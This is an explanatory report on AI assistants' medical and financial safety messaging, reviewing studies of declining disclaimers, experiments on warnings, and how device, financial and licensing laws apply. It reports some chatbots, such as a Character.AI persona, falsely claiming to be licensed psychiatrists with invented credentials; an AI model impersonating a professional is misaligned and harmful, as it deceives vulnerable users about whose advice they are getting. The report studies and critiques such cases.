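*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 questions based on what people type into search engines and symptom checkers. There were 100 questions each on symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results, and each model answered every question three times. The researchers looked for disclaimers with a text search and by reading the replies. They counted a disclaimer only if the model stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so "consult your physician" did not count.

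| Models from | Average with a disclaimer | Some of the models |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo (the only one) |
| 2023 | 12.4% | GPT-4 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 14.7%, Grok Beta 6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2%, Claude 3 Opus 7.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8%, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 0% |

Disclaimers did become less common, but the 26% figure is for a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added them to 80.7% of its replies about mental health and only 0.3% of those about medicines. A parent asking it about paracetamol was therefore very unlikely to see a disclaimer even before the fall.

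The researchers also showed models 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin, with questions such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" They report that the share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash still added a disclaimer to 68.8% of its replies about chest X-rays, and the unweighted average rate across the four 2025 models and three kinds of image is about 10%.

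Results for images also vary widely between studies. Sharma and colleagues found that the November 2024 version of GPT-4o added no disclaimers to its replies about mammograms. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of children's hip X-rays, found that GPT-4o added disclaimers to 96.9% of its replies. Differences in the wording of the prompts, the version of the model and the patients' ages could each explain part of the gap.

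Sharma and colleagues sent their questions to the models through the interface that businesses use, so they would not have seen a notice that a company displays beneath the chat window of its own app. A ChatGPT user may therefore see a disclaimer even when the model writes none.

### What newer models write instead

Nobody seems to have put the same 500 questions to 2026 models. The nearest thing to a repeat covers mental health only. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, wrote 19 cases, such as depression and panic disorder, in the voices of a clinician, a relative and the patient. They collected 35,055 replies from 41 models and had one of those models, GPT-5.6 Luna, code the replies. Overall, 11% of replies contained a not-a-doctor disclaimer and 85% recommended a professional. These are some of the results when the patient was writing:

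| Model | Not-a-doctor disclaimer | Recommends a professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1% | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2% | 99% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 94% |
| Grok 4.6 | 40% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 91% | 99% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo appears in both studies, with disclaimers in 80.7% of its mental health replies in one and 12% of its replies to patients in the other. The questions and counting rules clearly affect the results a lot, so the figures of 1% and 11% do not show that disclaimers have recovered. Of the 41 models, 21 used a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of replies. Disclaimer use seems to depend on the individual model, with no clear trend from older to newer ones.

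Models continued to refer people to professionals. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, gave four models 227 real patients' questions in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 replies indicated that the person should consult a professional. Grok 3, which wrote no disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues' study, did so in 89% of its replies. The referrals were more urgent when the symptoms were more serious. But most models also sent people to a doctor when self-care would have been enough to begin with, so patients could learn little from a referral alone about how ill they were.

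Specific warnings are common too. In Flathers and colleagues' generalised anxiety case, 541 replies mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative that can cause dependence. All but two warned about dependence, set a time limit or advised against the drug as a first choice. *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) found warnings in 94% to 99% of exercise plans from three models. It recorded whether each plan included a warning, which is easier to measure than whether the warning suited the patient.

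Models are also more cautious with patients in what they leave out, which a count of disclaimers would miss. Lisdexamfetamine is the only medicine that the US regulator has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked only what they would recommend, models named it in 92% of replies to clinicians and 18% of replies to patients. When patients asked specifically about medicines, the figure rose to 79%. A patient who doesn't know to ask about medicines will often not hear of the drug, and can't tell from the reply that a doctor would have received a fuller one.

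### Whether a caution changes the decision

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people handle wrong answers from AI. They distinguish scepticism, verification and reliance. A walker who asks an assistant about a bridge may doubt the answer (scepticism), may ring the warden to check it (verification), and may or may not act on it when choosing a path (reliance). A warning can make people more sceptical without changing what they do. Most of the experiments measured only reliance, so they can't show at which step a warning failed.

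General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which the warning in the title did not change how far medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In Germany, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed a chat about nanoparticles in sunscreen to 508 adults, half of whom also saw a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown. They measured effects with Cohen's *f*, on which 0.10 is conventionally small, and had decided beforehand to disregard anything below 0.15. The notice had an effect of 0.07 on trust in the chatbot and 0.06 on belief in what it wrote, while people's existing attitude to chatbots had an effect of 0.55 on trust. But the information in the chat was correct, so destroying trust in it would not have been a benefit.

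An experiment therefore needs both good and bad advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 Americans answer hard logic questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had chosen the advice so that much of it was wrong. Some participants saw only the advice. Others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with the uncertain words highlighted, or with the final answer left for them to work out.

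Across all groups, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36.0% to 46.1%. It would have reached 62.1% if people had always sided with whichever of the two, themselves or the model, was right. None of the cautions changed accuracy significantly. The researchers also calculated a ratio:

appropriate reliance = rate of following good advice ÷ rate of following bad advice

The reminder improved this ratio for the logic questions (*p* = 0.04) but not for the beans. This is modest support for disclaimers, especially as the researchers did not correct for making several comparisons. Highlighting and the unstated answer made people better at resisting bad advice on the logic questions, but neither significantly improved the ratio.

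The ratio matters because a caution can put people off good and bad advice alike. Suppose, with invented figures, that people follow 60% of good advice and 40% of bad advice, a ratio of 1.5. A disclaimer cuts these rates to 45% and 30%, which leaves the ratio unchanged. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, then in 1,000 answers the disclaimer stops people from following 5 bad ones and about 142 good ones. This might be worthwhile for advice on drug doses, where one bad answer can kill, but not for advice on which savings account to open. The tradeoff also gets worse as models improve, because there are fewer bad answers to stop people from following.

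Cautions work better when they contain information. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants judged whether game show contestants were lying. They did worse with a poor AI adviser than they would have alone, but their performance recovered once they learned how accurate the adviser was. Blanchard and colleagues report that descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail similarly helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because they make checking quick. Explanations without sources increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

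Stating uncertainty can help people judge how much to trust an answer if it reflects the model's real chance of being wrong. In one experiment in the review, which used medical questions, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." lowered people's confidence in the system. In another, researchers matched the wording of explanations to the model's internal confidence, and people's confidence moved closer to the model's actual accuracy. An assistant that hedges every sentence equally would lose this benefit.

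Even specific disclosure has limits. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two invented index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants learned that a bank with an interest in the choice had provided it. Training does not seem to be enough either, which makes a one-line disclaimer unlikely to work. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors still reasoned significantly worse than those whose suggestions had none.

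### Getting used to the message

People stop noticing messages they see often, an effect psychologists call habituation. Bo and colleagues raise the related problem of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that usually prove unfounded. They expect disclaimers to work best on new or occasional users, and suggest varying the disclaimers or showing them only where errors are frequent.

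This is plausible, but the experiments on AI advice provide little evidence about it. The typical participant in Bo and colleagues' experiment finished in under ten minutes and saw advice on four questions. Someone who asks ChatGPT five questions a day would see the same notice about 1,800 times in a year, and nobody seems to have measured its effect after that many viewings.

Some people miss the message the first time. In the sunscreen experiment, 55% of participants answered incorrectly when asked whether they had received information on the chatbot's data sources. The notice was still ineffective when those people were excluded from the analysis, so inattention was not the only problem.

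A message on every answer also has a purely statistical weakness. Suppose that 2% of an assistant's answers are dangerous. If all of them carry a disclaimer, an answer with a disclaimer has a 2% chance of being dangerous, which is what the user would have assumed without it. Now suppose that a warning appears on 100 answers in every 1,000, including 16 of the 20 dangerous ones. The chance is then 16% for an answer with the warning and about 0.4% for one without it. The user has learned something, and has a reason to read the next warning. (The four dangerous answers that carry no warning may now look safer than they did, which is a real cost.)

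In practice, disclaimers don't seem to distinguish dangerous answers from safe ones. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025) asked each model about ten eye problems, five times each. DeepSeek R1's disclaimers were almost unrelated to harm. All its replies about dry eye and about a scratched cornea had disclaimers, but none of the dry eye replies was potentially harmful, while all of the scratched cornea replies were. ChatGPT-4o's replies about the scratched cornea were also all potentially harmful, and none had a disclaimer. Ten problems is a small sample.

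### Should every answer have one?

Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical reply, because users may mistake a fluent answer for one that a clinician has approved. In the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, a reprinted Guardian report, Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who studies how people interact with AI, argues that disclaimers interrupt automatic trust. The report found that Google showed its health disclaimer only to people who clicked "Show more", at the very end and in a smaller, lighter font. Google replied that the summaries often mention seeking medical attention. In MIT Technology Review's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, Pataranutaporn suggests that companies may be dropping disclaimers to win trust and increase use, but Sharma and colleagues could not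 determine why the disclaimers disappeared.

The case for disclaimers is strongest when a product misleads people about what it is. Athni's *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals* describes a Character.AI persona called Emilie that claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave an invented licence number, according to a lawsuit by Pennsylvania. A clear statement that Emilie is a program would correct the dangerous belief that it is a psychiatrist. But a company's own advertising may contradict its disclaimer. Doctronic, a service that renews prescriptions, markets itself as an AI doctor while stating that it does not practise medicine.

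Opponents of a universal disclaimer argue that it mainly serves the company. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found that disclaimers varied more with the chatbot and the date than with the health complaint. It concludes that disclaimers may protect companies from liability, but that inconsistent or arbitrary ones are unlikely to improve users' health. Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* criticizes the decline in disclaimers, but it recommends accurate advice on the particular danger, such as a drug interaction, together with a referral. Regulators and legislators also disagree about disclaimers. The FCA has called for them, while New York's S7263 would give companies no protection for using them.

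The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Sharma and colleagues also want disclaimers to adapt to the severity of the case and the type of question, which would make them warnings. The two sides still disagree about putting a fixed sentence on every reply, and the experiments give little reason to do so. When people first ask about health or money, it would be reasonable to tell them once, in full-size type, what they are talking to. After that, the top of the reply is better used to warn them about the danger in the question they have just asked.

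### What a useful warning contains

"Be careful on the descent" is specific to mountains but gives the walker nothing to do. A useful warning needs a reason that applies to this case, a threshold at which the person should change course, and a next step. For the report's three questions, it might contain:

| Question | Reason | Threshold | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The way down from the hut | The east path depends on a footbridge, and it rained last night | The warden can't confirm the bridge, or you haven't crossed it by half past three | Stay at the hut, or go back to it |
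| Paracetamol for a child of 14 kg | The liquid comes in two strengths, and 8.75 ml is right only for the weaker one | The label reads 250 mg in 5 ml | Give 4.2 ml, or ring a pharmacist if you can't read the label |
| Giving up a final-salary pension | The exchange may also end your partner's pension | You have a partner and don't know what they would lose | Get the figure from the scheme before you request a transfer |

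Assistants leave the threshold vague more often than any other part of a warning. Reis and colleagues have a category for advice to see a doctor if symptoms persist or get worse. Such advice leaves the patient to decide how long to wait. A good threshold is something a worried person can observe without expertise, and it comes while there is still time to act. The noon rule on Mount Shasta meets both conditions, but "Turn round if you feel too tired" meets neither, because tired climbers near a summit are poor judges of how tired they are.

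As with any referral, the next step has to be one the person can take at that hour.

A model's confidence is a poor trigger for warnings, because in the psychiatric test by Weilnhammer and colleagues the models were highly confident in all 23 emergencies they missed. It would be safer to attach some warnings to types of question, for example by mentioning the medicine's strength whenever a reply gives a liquid dose in millilitres. Classifiers that detect risky queries could trigger others. If the danger depends on a fact the user can supply, the assistant should ask for it first. A parent who has already typed "120 mg in 5 ml" doesn't need a warning about other strengths, and leaving it out makes the remaining warnings easier to notice.

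### A test with coloured water

A developer could test the paracetamol warning without putting a child at risk. Each parent in the experiment would get an oral syringe, a bottle of coloured water and a chat in which the assistant gives a dose of 8.75 ml for a 14 kg child. That dose would be correct for the half of parents whose bottles are labelled 120 mg in 5 ml, but about double the proper dose for the others, whose bottles are labelled 250 mg in 5 ml.

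The researchers would randomly assign parents to see the answer alone, the answer with a standing disclaimer, or the answer with the warning about strength. In a fourth group, the assistant would ask for the strength before giving any dose. Following Blanchard and colleagues, the researchers would record separately whether parents doubted the answer, whether they looked at the label, whether they worked out the right dose, and how much liquid they drew up. Results from the bottles with the weaker liquid would show whether a caution also frightened parents away from a correct dose.

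If 40% of parents drew up the double dose after a disclaimer and 30% did so after the warning, about 350 parents with the stronger bottle in each group would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. To study habituation, the researchers could have people use the assistant for everyday questions for two months, with cautions appearing as usual, and give the bottle task to some at the start and to others at the end. A warning that worked only at the start should appear less often or look different each time. The researchers should also check whether parents in the group that answers a question first read the label, because a parent who guesses the wrong strength will receive an exact dose for the wrong bottle.

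## Which assistants existing rules cover: purpose, activity and profession

A regulator can order a developer to run something like the coloured-water test only if a law already gives it authority over the assistant. Most laws that might do so are older than chatbots, and each defines what it covers by purpose, activity or profession.

| Test | What decides | Covered | Usually not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
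| Purpose | What the maker offers the product for | An app sold for calculating children's doses | ChatGPT doing the same calculation |
| Activity | What the company does in the course of business | A firm's tool that recommends pension transfers | ChatGPT agreeing that a transfer makes sense |
| Profession | Whether a person would need a licence to do the same | A chatbot offered as a therapist in Illinois | Any assistant suggesting a way down a mountain |

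### Purpose: when software is a medical device

In the European Union, a product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, regulators look for that intention in the label, instructions, sales material and manufacturer's clinical evaluation. Under the regulation's preamble, general-purpose software is not a device, even when people use it in a hospital. Britain's definition, from 2002, is similar. American law also depends on intended use, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer it from a product's design and distribution as well as from the manufacturer's claims.

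In the EU, software that counts as a medical device and informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs approval from an independent body before sale, and the requirements are stricter where a mistake could do more harm. In Britain, much medical software is still in the lowest class, where makers certify their own products.

In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice applied the purpose test to hospital prescribing software made by Philips. It held that software is a medical device if its maker intends it to use a patient's own data to detect problems such as excessive doses, even if it does not act directly on the patient's body. Only the part of the program with the medical function needs the certification mark. An app that takes a child's weight and checks a paracetamol dose against the daily maximum is therefore probably a device. ChatGPT can do the same check, but OpenAI does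 not offer it for a specific medical purpose.

Britain's medical device regulator, the MHRA, took a similar view of language models in 2023. It thought a model was probably a medical device if a company had adapted or promoted it for medicine, and probably not if the developer offered it only for general purposes and made no medical claims. A disclaimer does not cancel a medical claim the company makes elsewhere. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. Three months later, the European Commission proposed simpler rules for medical devices, including software.

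In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*. Congress had exempted some of this software from the medical device rules in 2016, on four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information. It must give its recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the reasons for them independently. The FDA previously treated software that gave a doctor only one recommendation as a device. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules in such cases if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

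The exemption doesn't cover an assistant that advises patients, because its recommendations don't go to a professional. But a product needs an exemption only if it would otherwise count as a medical device, and a general chatbot usually doesn't. Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, told Fox Business that the agency would not go after products that only provide information, and named ChatGPT and Google as examples.

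### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI announced in the same week as the FDA's guidance, is a harder case. OpenAI said it was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and described uses such as understanding test results and preparing for appointments. At launch, OpenAI did not offer it in Britain, Switzerland or the European Economic Area.

The argument for calling it a medical device rests on what it does. Users could connect their medical records and describe their symptoms, and Ramaswamy and colleagues obtained triage recommendations from it. Well before the launch, Gilbert and colleagues had argued in *Nature Medicine* (2023) that chatbots giving medical advice need approval as devices. Weissman and colleagues, in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), found that two popular models readily gave the kind of advice that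 a medical product would need FDA authorisation to give.

OpenAI can reply that the triage test made ChatGPT Health choose a level of care, so it shows what the product can do, not what the company offers it for. A search engine will also find a page about almost any symptom, yet it isn't considered a medical device. This reading of the law is reasonable, but it is weaker in the United States, where the FDA may consider a product's design. A service built to receive medical records differs greatly from a search engine. OpenAI has also publicised its newer model's ability to recognise when someone may need urgent care. A regulator could treat that publicity as a claim about triage, though none seems to have done so.

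Under the purpose test, a developer that measures how often its assistant misses emergencies, fixes the errors and advertises the result moves closer to being a device maker. A developer that does no testing and calls its product a general assistant stays outside the device rules. The law therefore gives developers a reason to skip testing, even though a parent with a feverish child would prefer the assistant that had been tested and corrected.

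The EU's AI Act has the same weakness. It lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, but only for systems whose providers intend them for triage.

Dropping intention altogether would cause other problems. If any software that could answer a medical question were a medical device, ChatGPT would need approval as a whole, including the parts that write poems and computer code, and so would every new version. Regulating only the medical function, as the Court of Justice's approach suggests, would be more manageable. A regulator could, for example, require evidence for an assistant's dosing calculator and its advice on emergencies once enough people used them. The FDA already allows makers of AI devices to get planned updates approved in advance, so frequent changes need not make this impossible. It would be much harder to separate the medical function from the rest in free conversation,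 where a question about dinner can turn into one about an allergic reaction.

### Activity: the British perimeter

British financial law is supposed to regulate companies by what they do. Mills explains that the FCA can regulate an activity whether a bank, a technology firm "or even a dentist" carries it out. It is therefore a little surprising that the FCA considers general-purpose assistants to be outside its perimeter. In March 2026 it gave a reason close to the purpose test, saying that these tools "aren't set up to help consumers with financial advice", unlike a model that a firm deploys specifically for that.

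Fatchett, a lawyer, argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that this position "deserves serious scrutiny", and tested it by asking several widely available models for specific financial advice.

The objection has some support in the legislation. An authorised investment firm generally gives regulated advice only when it makes a personal recommendation. Companies without authorisation are still subject to a wider definition, which covers advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. An assistant's opinion of one named fund could meet that definition even if the user had revealed nothing about their finances. The legislation excludes newspapers, broadcasts and news services whose main purpose is not to give such advice, but a private chat doesn't fit any of those categories well.

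Fatchett's article also describes "genuine legal complications". A company needs authorisation only for an activity it carries on by way of business, and it is arguable whether a company that sells an assistant for everything is in the business of advising on investments. An exclusion covers some advice that companies based abroad give to British clients who seek it out themselves. As Mills notes, AI systems have no legal personality, so the assistant cannot be the adviser in law. The adviser would have to be the developer, whose staff never saw the question. Giving regulated advice without authorisation is a criminal offence.

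### A review, a request for disclaimers and no new law

In April 2026, the FCA's chief executive raised AI at an annual meeting with the Treasury. According to the minutes (HM Treasury, 2026), they agreed to work together to understand AI's effect on the regulatory perimeter. In July, Mills recommended that the FCA review general-purpose models within three to six months, which means by early January 2027.

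Under that recommendation, the review would cover how people use these tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt. Lawyers would examine three difficulties:

- where guidance becomes advice in a conversation
- how the "by way of business" test applies to a tool that does many other things
- how the rules on promoting products and arranging deals apply when one chat leads from a question to a purchase

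The FCA would then amend its guidance, ask the government to change the perimeter, or leave things as they are.

The third difficulty will matter more if developers change how they earn money. Mills mentions referral fees, paid placement and preferential routing. If a developer earns nothing extra when a user transfers a pension, calling the assistant an information service is at least plausible. It would be much less plausible if the developer received a fee from the company that receives the pension.

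Regulated firms have their own reason to want a review. Since April 2026, they have been able to apply for permission to offer targeted support, in which a firm makes a suggestion to a group of customers with similar characteristics. The developer of an AI assistant needs no permission, even though the assistant can tailor its answer to one person, which is closer to traditional advice. PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and advisers, welcomed the recommendation partly because it wants a "level playing field for regulated firms", according to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. These firms would gain from a limit on their unregulated competitors, so their support is weak evidence that such a limit would benefit savers. But they are right that the current rules put a heavier burden on the company offering the less personal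 service.

The FCA responded on 19 October 2026 with *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, a speech by its chief data, information and intelligence officer (Rusu, 2026). Grice quotes the speech, which called on AI providers to explain the limits of their models' financial information through "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". There is no deadline for the disclaimers. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA is folding six of Mills's seven recommendations into its existing work. The article does not name the seventh, so it is unclear from the report whether the review of general-purpose models is going ahead. On 22 October, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, told Professional Adviser that the regulator would not advocate a change in the law.

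No later decision seems to have changed which assistants the rules cover. The FCA issued a statement about AI agents on 24 November, but according to O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*, the statement was about what the regulator expects of firms, including transparent communication with customers.

The FCA's request for disclaimers is understandable, because many young investors wrongly believe that the law already protects them. A sentence such as "if this advice is wrong, you can't go to the ombudsman" would at least correct that belief. But the FCA regards these companies as outside its remit, so they can ignore the request. A disclaimer is also an odd remedy by the FCA's own standards, because it would be unlikely to excuse an authorised firm that had in fact given a personal recommendation.

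Mills suggests the Designated Activities Regime as an option between a request and full authorisation. It lets the Treasury bring one specific activity under FCA rules without requiring the company to become an authorised firm. For example, the Treasury could designate "answering questions about giving up a final-salary pension". The FCA could then require every assistant that answers such questions to mention the presumption against transferring and the need for advice above £30,000. This rule would not withhold any information from the 58-year-old, and testers could check compliance with a few dozen questions. The Treasury would still have to decide to use the regime this way, and the FCA has so far shown little interest in asking it to.

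### Impersonal advice in American law

American law also regulates by activity, but its boundaries are different. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation is an investment adviser and usually has to register. The definition covers written advice as well as advice given in meetings with clients. It excludes the publisher of a genuine newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation".

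The Supreme Court explained that exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory business after he was convicted of offences that included taking a client's money. He continued to publish newsletters that told subscribers which shares to buy and sell, and the SEC tried to stop him and lost. The Court held that the exclusion covered the newsletters because they gave all subscribers the same impersonal advice, contained genuine commentary, and came out on a regular schedule instead of whenever the market moved. Lowe would have needed to register if he had advised individual subscribers about their own portfolios.

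In Britain, a similar exclusion depends on a publication's main purpose, so a sheet of share tips may need authorisation even if every reader gets the same copy. In the United States, Lowe was allowed to publish a newsletter that contained little except share tips. Neither exclusion was written for a general-purpose assistant. An assistant has many purposes besides investment advice, which would help it in Britain if it counted as a publication. But it writes a separate answer for each user when they ask, which is nearly the opposite of the impersonal newsletter in *Lowe*.

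This suggests a distinction between two uses of the same assistant. An assistant that gives everyone who asks about index funds much the same explanation is doing roughly what Lowe did. If a user uploads a list of holdings and asks which to sell, the answer is personal in the sense the Court described. Advice given through software can be regulated, since the SEC has long supervised automated services known as robo-advisers. No court seems to have decided the harder questions of whether a monthly fee for an all-purpose assistant counts as compensation for investment advice, and whether OpenAI or Google is in the business of giving such advice.

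Even a decision against the developers would leave much of personal finance uncovered, because the Act is about securities. For example, the Act would not protect a saver who should pay off a credit card before opening a savings account.

### Profession: New York's bill

Under a test based on professions, coverage depends on whether a human would have needed a licence to give the same answer, not on what the product is for or what business its maker is in. The best-known proposal of this kind is New York's S7263, which its Senate sponsors amended in May 2026.

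The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025), identifies the "covered professions" by the articles of state education law that license them. They include medicine, dentistry, veterinary medicine, physical therapy, pharmacy, nursing, podiatry, optometry, engineering and architecture. New York regulates investment advisers under securities law, so the list does not cover them.

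Before the amendment, according to Perkins Coie, the bill barred companies from letting their chatbots give any "substantive" response, information or advice that would amount to a crime of unlicensed practice if a person gave it. It also barred legal advice that only a lawyer may give. Anyone who suffered a loss from a violation could sue for actual damages, and could also recover legal fees if the violation was wilful. The bill required companies to tell users that they were talking to a machine, in the language of the chat and in type at least as large as any other text on the site, but doing so was no defence.

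The bill places this duty on the "proprietor", meaning whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, and excludes a developer that only licenses the technology. If a hospital builds a patient chatbot on an OpenAI model, the hospital is the proprietor and can be sued. OpenAI would be the proprietor of ChatGPT. This reverses the pattern in the developers' policies, which restrict business customers more than the developers' own chatbots.

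It is unclear how the bill would apply to the parent who asks about paracetamol. In New York, practising medicine means diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for a human disease, pain, injury or physical condition. A neighbour who reads the dose off a chart and multiplies it by the child's weight does not usually commit a crime, so an assistant could arguably do the same lawfully. An assistant that tells the parent "this is only a cold" comes closer to diagnosing. Perkins Coie expects disputes over the words "substantive" and "practice", and thinks companies might respond by filtering health and legal uses or abandoning them altogether. The parent would then also lose help with calculating the dose, although that help was probably lawful.

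The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) records no vote by the full Senate and no action after the bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026. The bill was also ready for a vote in May 2025, but it went to the Rules Committee that June and started again in January 2026. An identical Assembly bill was awaiting a vote in June 2026. New York's two-year legislative session ends with 2026, so unless both chambers act in December, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

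### Therapy bans and false credentials

States have acted faster on therapy, and seven now ban AI therapy in some form. Nevada and Illinois did so first, in the summer of 2025.

In Illinois, only a licensed professional may provide therapy or offer it to the public. Therapists can use AI for paperwork and, with some conditions, for tasks such as keeping notes, but they may not let it talk to clients as a therapist or make therapeutic decisions on its own. The state can fine violators up to $10,000. The law exempts peer support and religious counselling, and also self-help material that doesn't purport to be therapy. Nevada forbids AI providers to present a system as able to give professional mental health care, with penalties of up to $15,000.

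These laws cover a product called "AI Therapist" much more clearly than they cover ChatGPT. Someone who tells a general assistant about their panic attacks every night may receive something very like therapy, but OpenAI has not offered it as therapy. A profession test worded this way is in effect a purpose test and has the same gap. The gap may be deliberate, since a law that covered every comforting reply would be very hard to obey. But a ban can then remove specialised products, including carefully tested ones, and leave people in distress with the general assistants they were already using.

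False credentials are easier to regulate. Claiming to be a doctor without a licence is an offence in most places, whatever the quality of the advice. A California law that took effect in January 2026 extends this principle to AI. It bars developers and deploying businesses from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed professional is giving the care, and the state's licensing boards can enforce it. In August 2025, Texas's attorney general opened an investigation into Meta and Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly presented themselves as mental health professionals. Pennsylvania's lawsuit over "Emilie", the Character.AI persona with an invented licence number, applies the same principle.

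This is probably the least controversial limit in the field. It takes no useful information away from anyone, and a tester can detect a violation by asking the chatbot whether it is a doctor. But it solves very little of the problem in this report. The assistant that told a user with a brain haemorrhage to lie down in a dark room made a dangerous mistake without claiming to be a doctor.

### Utah's narrow permission

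Utah's approach is almost the opposite of New York's. Its officials can agree with an individual company to relax particular rules for a limited time and under certain conditions. Under one such agreement, an AI service renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

In October 2026 the state allowed a company called Nolla Health to go further and issue new prescriptions for acne. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), sets out the conditions. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and human review loosens in stages:

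| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a sample each week |

The numbers in the table are small. If physicians found no serious error in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of cases. After 500 without an error, the upper limit would be about 0.6%. That is probably enough evidence for creams, because most mistakes would cause irritation that the patient notices and can stop, but it is far too little for a medicine that could kill one patient in a thousand. A state that copied this scheme should make the stages longer when the worst outcome is more serious.

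The scheme has several advantages over a ban. Mistakes during the first stage reach a doctor before they reach a patient. The state learns how the system performs on real people. The company also benefits from good results, whereas under the purpose test it would benefit more from avoiding medical claims.

Utah's approach works because the permission is narrow. The state knows which company is responsible, what the AI may prescribe and when each stage ends. This doesn't carry over directly to an assistant that answers any question from anyone, but a regulator could still borrow the method for one function at a time. For example, pharmacists might approve an assistant's first few thousand children's doses before parents see them, then review a sample of later ones. Parents would have to wait for the pharmacist during the first stage, so a developer would be wise to run that stage in the daytime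 and keep the existing service at night.

The method also needs reviewers. At 300 million health users a week, checking even one conversation in 10,000 would mean at least 30,000 reviews a week. A large developer could pay for sampling on that scale, but approval in advance is feasible only in a trial, not across the whole service.

### Route advice, which none of the tests reaches

Suggesting a walking route has no medical purpose and is not a regulated financial activity. The profession test comes closest to covering it, because some places license mountain guides. Great Britain licenses companies that lead under-18s on mountain treks for payment, and France reserves much paid guiding for people with the required diploma. But these rules apply to people who take others into the mountains, so anyone may write a guidebook without a licence or diploma.

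New York, a near-exception, requires a licence for anyone who, for hire, directs, instructs or aids others in hiking. Read literally, "instructs" might cover a paid assistant that plans a route up a mountain. But the rule is part of the state's environmental law, and nobody seems to have applied it to software. S7263-A would not cover guiding, since its professions come from the education law.

The absence of a regulator doesn't prevent rescuers, map makers and developers from writing a guideline. They could base it on the failures in the reported rescues and in the Polish journalist's trial:

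| The assistant should | How to test it | Case it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Take routes from a map that grades the difficulty of paths | Ask for a shortcut past known climbing ground | Świnicka Ławka |
| Ask about the date, the party and its experience before recommending a route | Leave these out and see whether it asks | Unnecessary Mountain |
| Adjust walking times to the season and the slowest walker | Compare its times with those of local guides | The Slovak Tatras in November |
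| Give a turn-round time for any summit | Request a plan for a long climb | Mount Shasta |
| Check the official conditions bulletin, and give its date | Ask on a day with a bad bulletin | The Slovak Tatras in November |
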